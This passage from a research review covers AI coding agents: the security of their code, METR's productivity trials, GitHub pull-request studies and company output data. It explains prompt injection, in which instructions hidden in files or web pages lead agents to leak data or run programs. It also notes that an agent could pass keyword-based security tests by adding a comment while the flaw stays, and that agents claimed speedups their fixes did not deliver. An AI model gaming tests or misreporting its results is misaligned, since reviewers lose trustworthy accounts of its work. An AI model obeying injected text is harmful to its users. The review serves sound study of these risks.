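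Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, about twice the human rate. But its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, and longer changes are more likely to contain a suspicious line. Per line, the difference between each agent and the human programmers was negligible. The Claude Code figure is also based on only 241 pull requests.

Kraishan notes that a matching pattern isn't a confirmed vulnerability. People also choose which jobs to give an agent and may keep the sensitive ones for themselves. So the study is decent evidence against the idea that agents in 2025 filled public projects with obviously dangerous code, but it can't show whether an agent or a person would write safer code for the same sensitive task, such as building a login page.

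Most of agents' pull requests don't affect security much. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, those that drew no comments, caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities in the project, though some may have introduced one flaw while fixing another. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by agents. The weaknesses these introduced were mostly familiar ones, including injection.

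### Instructions hidden in project content

An agent can also cause harm as it works, before anyone reviews its code. The user's request and everything the agent reads go into the same prompt, so the model has to infer which parts are instructions. If a comment in a file or a sentence on a web page reads like an order, the model may follow it, even though the user never wrote it. This is called prompt injection. It closely resembles SQL injection, in which a database treats someone else's text as a command, but language models still lack the dependable way of separating commands from data that databases have.

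The shop's owners might trust their own files, but an agent working on the shop's code could also read material that strangers can write, such as a customer's bug report, the delivery company's help pages or a free software package that the shop depends on.

Weaknesses to prompt injection were widespread in AI coding tools in late 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities over six months in tools including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and Windsurf. An attacker could combine prompt injection with a product's normal features to expose private data or run programs on the user's machine. Twenty-four of the vulnerabilities received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Marzouk said that some methods worked against every tool he tested.

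These findings show that many products had the weakness, but not how often an attack would succeed or how often anyone has tried one on real users. The vendors may have fixed these flaws since then. Reviewers can't be relied on to catch this kind of harm, because an agent could leak a password while working and still submit a good pull request. Sandboxes and limited credentials address the problem more directly by restricting what a misled agent can access.

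### Flaws that scanners and attack tests miss

Many teams check code with a static scanner, a program that looks for dangerous patterns without running the code. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) cites evidence that no single scanner finds every vulnerability and that several scanners together can still miss many.

Scanners also give conflicting results. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ code that models wrote with and without a request for secure code. The scanner CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in the code written without the request and 29 in the code written with it. Another scanner, Snyk Code, found 10 types without the request and 12 with it. Depending on which scanner it used, a team could conclude that the request had helped or that it had made the code slightly less secure.

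An early version of one of Kraishan's search patterns produced false alarms by mistaking ordinary references between files for a security flaw, which inflated the count for that flaw roughly 150-fold before he corrected it. Wu and colleagues found that some of the security tests they inherited could miss real flaws because they looked for particular words in the code. An agent could pass by adding the right comment and leaving the vulnerability in place, so the researchers rewrote those tests to attack the running program.

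An attack test gives stronger evidence when it succeeds, but it covers only known flaws. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) points out that an agent may avoid the old vulnerability but introduce a different one, so it adds a static scanner to look for new flaws. Without such a check, code with a new flaw counts as secure. The share of secure solutions in the studies above is therefore an upper limit for the tasks they used.

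The hardest flaws to detect may be missing access checks, because every line of the code can look normal. Suppose an online shop's order page shows order 1042 to anyone who types that number into the web address. A scanner would find no dangerous pattern in the code, and the page would pass a test for SQL injection. Wu and colleagues included seven vulnerabilities of this type in their tests. The agents' code worked in 98.4% of attempts, but it both worked and blocked unauthorized users in only 19.8%. The tests could detect these flaws only because someone had already found the same ones in real applications.

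## Randomised trials with developers

Benchmarks and security tests measure the quality of code that an agent produces by itself. But programmers often work alongside the agent, and their employer pays for their time as well as for the tokens. To tell whether an agent saves programmers time, the employer would need to know how long the same work takes without it.

It's hard to tell from ordinary work records whether an AI agent saves time. If a programmer gives the agent the easy jobs and keeps the hard ones, the agent's jobs will take less time even if the agent doesn't help. In a randomised trial, chance decides which jobs, or which people, get AI. Hard jobs then tend to be split evenly between the two groups, so if the difference in time is larger than luck would explain, AI probably caused it.

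### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks and reported how many hours each took, including time spent on changes after review. Because they chose the tasks before the coin flip, they could not look more productive with AI just because it wrote longer code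 or split one change into several.

Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but slightly harder tasks had been randomly assigned to AI, so they used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. In fact, a job that would take an hour by hand took them about 71 minutes with AI, though they believed it had taken 48. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), so their error was specifically about the effect of AI.

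The developers were free to ignore the AI whenever it didn't help, so a developer who could tell when it helped should rarely have been slower. Some may have accepted slower work because it took less effort. A few said using AI was easier, but the evidence on this is unclear.

Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings of 74 tasks to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

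Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 20 possible explanations: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The trial was too small to test each of these separately. It also provides little evidence about agents in late 2026, because the models were much weaker and the developers weren't running several agents in parallel.

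### The follow-up and its missing data

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks, and was again randomised by task.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
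|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls these data "very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. Its doubts are mostly about developers and tasks that never entered the trial.

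More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. These developers expected the most from it. If they were even partly right, the trial left out the developers AI helps most, and its result understates the speedup.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. This also makes the measured speedup too small, possibly by a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, which the developer keeps out of the trial. The trial then measures a 5% saving, but the saving over all ten tasks is 20%.

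METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Lower pay gives developers less reason to accept working without AI, so the cut probably pushed the result in the same direction. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some of the difference could come from a change in who took part.

Some developers dropped tasks after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. If developers mostly dropped the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again understate the speedup from AI.

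Working hours were hard to count once developers ran agents in the background. If an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does something else, recording all 40 minutes makes AI look slower than it is, but recording only the few minutes spent typing the request makes it look faster, because that leaves out the attention the developer gave to checking on the agent. Developers also said that the finished work sometimes differed in quality, number of tests or amount of documentation depending on whether they had used AI, which could also bias the results in either direction.

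METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. It also says the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. The lower-bound claim depends on developers being able to tell where AI will help them, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt that they can.

The blogger TFD tested this assumption with the trial's public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026). The speedup was 6% over the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developers' expectations therefore seem to have had some basis, although TFD picked the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large contrast.

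TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains would have been near the top of the observed range. The estimated speedup rose to about 20%. TFD doesn't present this as a best guess, and no adjustment can recover the results of tasks that nobody submitted.

### How large the gains feel now

METR does not appear to have run a third trial. In July 2026 it used an economic model to estimate gains for AI researchers. Its main new evidence is a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026, in which the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast.

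That answer may overstate the gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who, on two or more questions, claimed at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. It found public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Still, the models had improved a great deal since early 2025, so nobody knows whether the gap between felt and measured speed is still about 40 percentage points. METR knew of only one study that had measured both in the same developers, its own first trial.

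The same respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work than in its speed, at 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the difference may arise because people change which tasks they do. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. If AI halves the time per pull request and the engineer still divides the day equally, the daily output becomes four documents and eight pull requests.

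With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a speedup of 50%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. For example, if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by about 41%. The range widens quickly as AI improves. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

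A programmer can be right that AI triples their speed on the tasks they do now and still produce much less than three times the value, because many of those tasks weren't worth doing before AI made them quicker.

### Where AI did speed people up

Other trials found clear gains. Becker and colleagues cite one by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which developers finished 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, and one by Paradis and colleagues (2024), which found a 21% speedup at a large company. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, describes the results of such experiments as mostly but not uniformly positive.

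The difference in tasks may explain why Peng and colleagues found a gain and METR found a loss. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a very basic web server from scratch, and the developers could see the tests it had to pass. The model had probably trained on many similar programs, since plenty exist online. METR's developers had to fit each change into a large old project and satisfy a reviewer with high standards. Better AI can't explain the gain, because the tools in METR's trial were about two years newer.

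Experience probably matters too. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three company trials with 4,867 developers in total. Access to an assistant that suggested code completions raised the number of finished tasks by 26% on average, and less experienced developers gained more. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. Similarly, in METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best.

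A count of finished tasks can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces, so the 26% isn't directly comparable with a change in hours. Results in this field are often hard to compare because studies measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the studies they reviewed, though each study typically used about five.

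For the shop, these results suggest that a contractor who has never seen the code would save more time on the rename than the programmer who wrote it. But the contractor is also less likely to know that the delivery company needs the old label, so the time saved may come with more risk, which none of these trials tested.

### Maintenance and learning

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant takes the next programmer longer to understand, which could cancel out any time saved in writing it. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants wrote code with or without an AI assistant. In the second, other developers extended that code without AI.

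The developers in the second phase did about equally well with both kinds of code, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Borg and colleagues saw no consistent warning signs, but they name two risks for later research to study. Assistants may produce far more code than a project needs, and developers may build up "cognitive debt" as they leave more of the thinking to the assistant.

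The results look less reassuring when an agent writes the code. A 2026 paper, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, compares pairs of pull requests in which the second task is the same but builds on either a person's code or an agent's. The agents' code consistently caused more trouble in the second task. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because a programmer who works with an assistant can tidy the code along the way.

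AI may also affect what programmers learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave developers tasks using an asynchronous programming library they had not used before, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. Asynchronous programming lets a program start one job while it waits for another to finish. Afterwards, all the developers took a quiz on the library.

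The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could be due to chance. People who handed the whole job to the AI worked somewhat faster but learned less. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

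The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need those skills to oversee AI-written code. If the shop's new programmer learns the delivery system by having an agent do all the work on it, they may later be worse at noticing when the agent breaks it.

The trial had only 52 participants, 26 in each group, as the newsletter Engineer's Codex notes, and it tested one library over one short session. No participant reviewed a real pull request, so the link to review is plausible but unproven. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes similar results from repeated experiments, in which AI improved people's immediate work while their unaided ability stayed flat or fell, though how people used the AI made a substantial difference.

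### Trials when few people will work without AI

METR's second trial ran into trouble because AI had become so useful, or at least so popular, that many developers wouldn't work without it. One participant compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The developers who rely most on agents are now the hardest to study in trials that require working without AI, and they are probably the ones companies most want to know about.

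METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks. But even more developers might refuse to join under that design, and the estimates would be less precise because developers differ so much in speed.

Another option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, with 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour on average. Each round needs engineers who haven't seen the tasks, since people would be faster the second time. Fixed tasks also lose the main strength of METR's first trial, which was that people worked on their own projects.

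Time per task is also becoming a less useful measure. If a programmer supervises five agents for an hour, dividing that hour by five assumes that each task needed equal attention. METR's trials also leave out the reviewer's time. That time may matter a great deal, since *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a bottleneck in code review at companies that had adopted agents.

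The remaining obstacle is cost, which grows as agents improve because developers must still do the comparison tasks without AI. The developer who avoided submitting 20-hour jobs would have earned $1,000 from METR for doing one without AI, even at the reduced rate, and $100 for doing it with AI.

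## Pull-request records from open-source projects

METR's trials covered fewer than a hundred developers, while GitHub's public records cover millions of pull requests. The records include the code, comments, dates and final decision for each pull request, so they show how projects treat agents' work outside an experiment. Merges and rejections are imperfect measures of the code's quality, because a merge often means only that the developer who ran the agent kept the result, and many rejections have little to do with the code.

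### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Most of these studies use AIDev, a dataset that Hao Li and colleagues compiled. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIDev's fourth version holds 2.7 million pull requests by six agents: Copilot, Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Jules. Of these, 71,677 went to projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. This version ends on October 24, 2025, so it contains no work by the models on sale in late 2026.

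Researchers can only count agents that leave a trace. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) searched for three kinds: a bot account that opens the pull request, a signature in the saved changes, and a branch name with a prefix such as "codex/". Branch names vary in reliability. Among pull requests that only the branch name had flagged, they found other evidence of an agent for 95% of the "codex/" branches but only 42% of the "claude/" ones. The rest could have come from a person or an agent.

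Many agents leave no trace. OpenAI's command-line version of Codex adds no trackable signature by default, and some projects squash each pull request into a single saved change, which can erase the signatures that other agents add. The "human" pull requests in these studies therefore include an unknown amount of AI-written code.

The account that opens a pull request also affects who merges it. Copilot, Devin and Jules use bot accounts, so somebody else has to merge their work. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work under the developer's own account. Qi and colleagues studied fixes meant to make software faster and found that the developer who ran the agent had also merged 81% of Codex's accepted fixes, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's.

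### Merge rates for agents and people

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' pull requests in AIDev with other pull requests from the same projects and period. The table combines the paper's counts for contributors with different amounts of code in the project. Its last column excludes comments by bots and by whoever opened the pull request.

| Who opened it | Closed pull requests | Merged | Merged ones that nobody else reviewed or commented on |
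|---|---|---|---|
| A bot account | 8,596 | 55.3% | 1.7% |
| A person with an agent | 23,765 | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| A person, no agent detected | 169,250 | 82.7% | 19.8% |

Depending on the row, agents' work looks either much worse than people's or about as good. The code in the first two rows may not differ that much. A bot's pull request has to satisfy a person, while a developer working with an agent can discard bad attempts before opening a pull request, and may then be free to merge the rest. Gao and colleagues suspect that people also give agents the easier tasks.

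A fairer comparison uses pull requests by the same developers on the same projects. A study by Watanabe and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), did this for Claude Code and found that its pull requests had a lower merge rate than those written by hand.

The ranking of agents also depends on the kind of work. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 11,048 closed pull requests of all kinds, in projects with at least 500 stars, and found that 61% were merged. After they removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed, Cursor's merge rate was 71% and Copilot's was 59%. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, Copilot's rate was higher, at 50% to Cursor's 42%. Across all agents, 57% of performance fixes were merged, not far below the 61% for work of all kinds.

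Acceptance rates also varied by type of project. Maintainers accepted 67% to 69% of agents' performance fixes to libraries, content projects and server software, but only 40% of those to tools that build programs from source code. A company that picks an agent by its overall merge rate may therefore be measuring differences in the agents' projects and users more than differences in the agents.

### What 717 pull requests showed on reading

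Peralta and colleagues read 717 of the pull requests by hand, 353 rejected and 364 merged, to find out what the outcomes meant. Two people classified each one separately and agreed almost every time.

Only 35.7% of the rejections showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had to do with how the project was run. For example, somebody had already fixed the problem, or the pull request was only a test or had sat untouched for too long. The researchers could find no reason for the remaining 33.1%.

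These shares can change how the agents compare. Devin's merge rate was 54% and Codex's was 71%, but clear failures made up 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's. If those shares hold for all their rejections, and only clear failures count against an agent, Devin scores 83% and Codex 84%. If unexplained rejections also count as failures, the scores are 68% and 75%. Either way, the gap is much smaller than the 17 points between the raw merge rates.

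Devin does badly on raw acceptance rates partly because it closes its own pull requests when nobody responds. Qi and colleagues describe a pull request to fix the scheduling software Cal.com that no person commented on. After almost nine days, Devin posted a notice about inactivity and closed the pull request one second later. The dataset counts this as a rejection, though possibly nobody at the project looked at the code.

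Merges, by contrast, can overstate what an agent did on its own. In 7.7% of the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added changes before merging. The reviewers' changes mostly supplied missing tests, repaired the automatic checks or applied the project's conventions, and less often altered the main feature. Reviewers gave feedback or added changes in this way on 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but on only one of Codex's 167.

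That contrast doesn't show that Codex needed less help, because its users can correct the code on their own computers before they open a pull request, and the public record would show only the corrected version. The small sample for Claude Code has the same problem. Peralta and colleagues saw no human help in any of its eight merged pull requests, but Qi and colleagues cite Watanabe's finding that a person had revised nearly half of Claude Code's accepted work before it was merged.

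### Performance fixes merged without measurement

Fixes meant to make a program faster are a good way to test whether a merge is evidence that a change works, because anyone can run the old and new versions and compare their speed. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 such fixes by agents in AIDev, of which projects had merged 625 and rejected 480. Only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Reviewers asked for a measurement in just 13 of the 480 rejections.

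The researchers built 30 of the merged fixes and ran each version 12 times at three workload sizes. Eighteen fixes delivered a real improvement and matched the agent's claimed figure, if it gave one. Three made the program faster, but by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover.

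One developer used Codex to try to stop the audio library wavesurfer.js from recalculating frequency data every time a user zoomed in. He merged the 19-line fix four minutes after opening the pull request, and nobody commented. The new code checks storage for the data but never saves it there, so the program still recalculates it for the recordings the fix was meant to help.

Qi and colleagues also tested rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a speed-up. Of the 23 they could run, only six achieved at least half the claimed improvement. One was described as making a function two to seven times faster, but it was slower at every size they tried. This doesn't show that maintainers were good at spotting bad fixes, because most gave no reason for rejecting them. The success rates for merged and rejected fixes aren't comparable, since the two groups were chosen and tested differently. For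 most of the rejected fixes, a Claude agent had to make up a small workload, which may not resemble real use.

The strongest predictor of a merge was the share of agents' earlier pull requests that the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. The presence of tests made no detectable difference.

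The code itself still seems to affect whether a fix is merged. The researchers showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes without revealing which had been merged. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent for the same project. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was easier to read or added less unnecessary complexity. Deletions also made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes. Maintainers may therefore notice when a fix is too complicated, even if they seldom check whether it makes the program faster.

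### Who reviews agents' work

Gao and colleagues' figure of 79.0% without outside review is much higher than the 19.8% for other people's pull requests, but some of the difference comes from how they counted. A developer's comments on an agent's work count as outside review if a bot account opened the pull request, but not if the developer opened it under their own name.

The researchers' most surprising result concerns contributors who owned none of the project's existing code. When these people used an agent, projects merged 84.8% of their pull requests, in about four hours on average, and 87% of the merged ones had no outside review. Some of these contributors were probably team members merging their own agents' work, so the figures don't necessarily mean that projects were accepting strangers' AI-written code unread. Strangers can't merge their own work on GitHub, and the researchers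 measured ownership only once, just before the project's first AI-assisted pull request. A programmer who joined the team a week later would still count as owning no code months afterwards.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, had the same difficulty with a different collection of GitHub records. They found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests had no reviewer except the developer who invoked the agent, while 21.5% of people's had none except the author. But if the invoking developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's.

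Their records also suggest that projects have become less careless about reviewing agents' work. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to close to the level for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. Agarwal and colleagues point to another study in which individual reviewers approved agents' work more often and commented less over time. Both findings could be true, because a project can review more of its agents' work while each reviewer looks less closely.

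The most recent figures come from Bodkin and colleagues, who examined 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers, from labs to large companies with AI projects. In June 2026, someone other than the author had formally reviewed 71.2% of merged pull requests with signs of AI use and 78.8% of those without. The gap almost disappears, at 78.1% and 78.2%, when the researchers give more weight to projects with more regular contributors.

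The two methods measure different things. Suppose a project with two programmers merges 900 AI-written pull requests and reviews half of them, while a project with 50 programmers merges 100 and reviews 80%. Counting every pull request equally gives a review rate of 53%, which is the better guide to how much unreviewed code exists. Weighting the projects by their number of programmers gives 79%, which is closer to what a typical programmer on these projects would see. The researchers' result therefore suggests that a few very productive projects account for most of the gap.

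Review is much rarer for the busiest accounts. Bodkin and colleagues call an account a "fleet operator" if it merged at least 300 pull requests in any quarter they studied, and 42 accounts did. In June 2026, only 19.8% of these accounts' merged pull requests had a human review, or 43.9% with the weighting by contributors. Some fleet operators may run many agents at once, but the label depends only on volume. Their review rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before agents were common.

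The paper also reports that reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the rate fell by 54% for pull requests without detected AI use, and the June rate for AI-assisted ones was 64% below the same starting point. Most of this fall is due to longer pull requests. The counts work out to a drop of only about a quarter in comments per reviewed pull request, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to about 1.1 in June 2026, with or without AI.

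### Review bots and failed pull requests

Some projects use bots for some of their code review. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) looked at agents' pull requests in AIDev that had received comments but no formal decision to approve, dismiss or request changes. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 reviewed only by bots and 68.37% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people.

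Pull requests reviewed only by bots may fail to merge for reasons other than the bot review. A maintainer who has no interest in a change may never comment on it, which leaves the bot as its only reviewer. The lack of interest then causes both the bot-only review and the failure to merge. Bot-only pull requests were also twice as likely to be still open when the data ended. Among closed pull requests, 56% of the bot-only ones and 76% of the comparison group had merged, a somewhat smaller gap than among all pull requests.

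The sample also favors pull requests that a bot criticized, because it includes only those with at least one review comment and so misses cases where a bot found no problems and posted nothing. The most common reviewer among the rejected bot-only pull requests was GitHub's security scanner, which had commented on 36 of the 98. The scanner normally comments when it suspects a flaw, so these pull requests may have been worse from the start.

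Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for part of the gap. In 60.2% of the rejected bot-only pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem, according to a method based partly on keywords. But the researchers scored only rejected pull requests, and the merged ones may have been just as noisy.

Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 agent pull requests. Projects merged 67% of the pull requests, many of which people may also have reviewed. A language model rated the comments 6.9 out of 10 for relevance and 8.7 for conciseness. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, and their comments were less relevant on average, but both correlations were weak (about 0.2). Large or difficult changes could easily both attract more comments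 and take longer to merge. Giving bots code with planted defects would test more directly what they catch.

### The burden on maintainers and projects' rules

An agent can produce a pull request in minutes, but a maintainer still has to work out whether the project wants it. Agarwal and colleagues describe a concern among open-source developers that low-quality AI contributions will overwhelm the maintainers who have to review them. Their evidence comes from developers' writing on blogs and Reddit, which documents the complaint but doesn't measure how many hours maintainers lose. Farrag cites research on forum discussions in which developers make the same complaint.

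Part of a reviewer's job is to supply knowledge that isn't in the changed code. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that at least 6.5% named something elsewhere in the project, such as an existing function the agent could have used. These comments were more common in larger projects, but people's pull requests showed a similar pattern. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agents need more of this help than people do.

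It is also hard to predict which pull requests will take up a maintainer's time. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained models on information available when a pull request opens. The models predicted acceptance well, but they predicted the number of comments and the time to merge only modestly well.

Few projects had written rules about agents in 2025. Gao and colleagues read a sample of project documents that mentioned an agent by name or contained the word "agent", and found guidance on AI contributions in 19 of 145 projects (13%). The true share could be higher, because the search would have missed rules that mentioned only "AI" or "LLMs", or lower, because it also skipped documents that used none of the search terms and may have had no guidance.

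The most common rules ask contributors to say when they used AI. One project tells them to "prefix your commit message with AI:", and another asks them to "disclose any use of LLMs". Other rules limit what AI may do. For example, some require a person to write certain files, or warn that an AI summary isn't enough by itself. Fifteen of the 19 projects had mentioned agents before their first AI-assisted pull request, but none revised its guidance afterwards, while the tools were changing quickly.

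If contributors followed a rule to disclose AI use, reviewers would know which changes involved AI, and records like AIDev would be more complete. Maintainers would still have as much to read. A rule that contributors must understand and test their changes could reduce that reading, but maintainers can't easily check whether contributors have done so.

### What the public record leaves out

Reading code leaves no trace on GitHub. Most of these studies would count an agent's change as unreviewed if a maintainer studied it for an hour on their own computer and merged it without comment, but as reviewed if the maintainer approved it after a glance. Figures such as 79.0% therefore measure visible review by other people, and the share of code that nobody read could be much lower.

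Most of the studies also don't track what happens to the code after a change is merged. Qi and colleagues cite research on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that a merge is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. If the shop's maintainer merged the rename and the sales report broke at the end of the month, the change would still be counted as a success in AIDev.

Several of these papers use the same dataset, AIDev, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. If AIDev systematically omits one way of using agents, these papers all lack it. Popular open-source projects also have volunteer maintainers and unknown contributors, whereas at most companies reviewers and authors are colleagues.

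The records are most useful when researchers examine the code as well as the outcome. GitHub keeps the versions from before and after a change, even for many rejected pull requests, so other people can run them years later. By running both versions, Qi and colleagues showed that some merged fixes had made programs slower, which they could not have learned from the merge rate alone.

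## Records of developers' output at work

An employer's records can show when a programmer began using an agent and how much they spent on it, because the company pays for the tools and keeps the usage logs. GitHub's public records seldom show either. Employers' records also cover the same people for years, whereas METR's trials lasted months. But people at work mostly choose when to use AI, so researchers need a way to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed.

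*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually good records of developers' output from a company with several hundred engineers that sells customer-support software. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and put no limit on tokens.

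### Comparing developers with their own past

For each developer, He and colleagues compared monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. Simply comparing AI users with their coworkers would have been misleading, because the early adopters already opened far more pull requests than other developers before they had the tools. Since output can also change for reasons that affect everyone, such as a quiet December or pressure from management, the researchers subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same.

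The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in output among developers who start using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stays the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use Claude Code (up 30%), while those colleagues go from 20 to 22 (up 10%), the estimated effect of AI is about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). The design is called "staggered" because developers started at different times, so the researchers lined them up by starting month. In the main sample of 564 developers, 451 used AI at some point and 113 never did, according to the logs.

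The answer is right only if the developer's output would otherwise have changed at the same rate as the colleagues'. The records partly support this, because adopters' output wasn't already climbing in the months before they started. But if the developer started using Claude Code when moving to a project with many easy features to build, the method would count the effect of the easier project as an effect of AI.

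### A doubling after ten months

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. New hires don't explain the increase, since the 246 developers who were active throughout opened 2.3 times as many. Output barely changed when the technology chief announced the target, and it took ten months to double.

AI may not have caused all of that. In the analysis He and colleagues prefer, which compares developers only with coworkers in the same month, AI use accounts for a rise in output to about 1.46 times the earlier level. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI and roughly another 31% as they used it more. The second increase is less certain, because developers who produce more code also record more AI use, so high output could be causing the heavy use.

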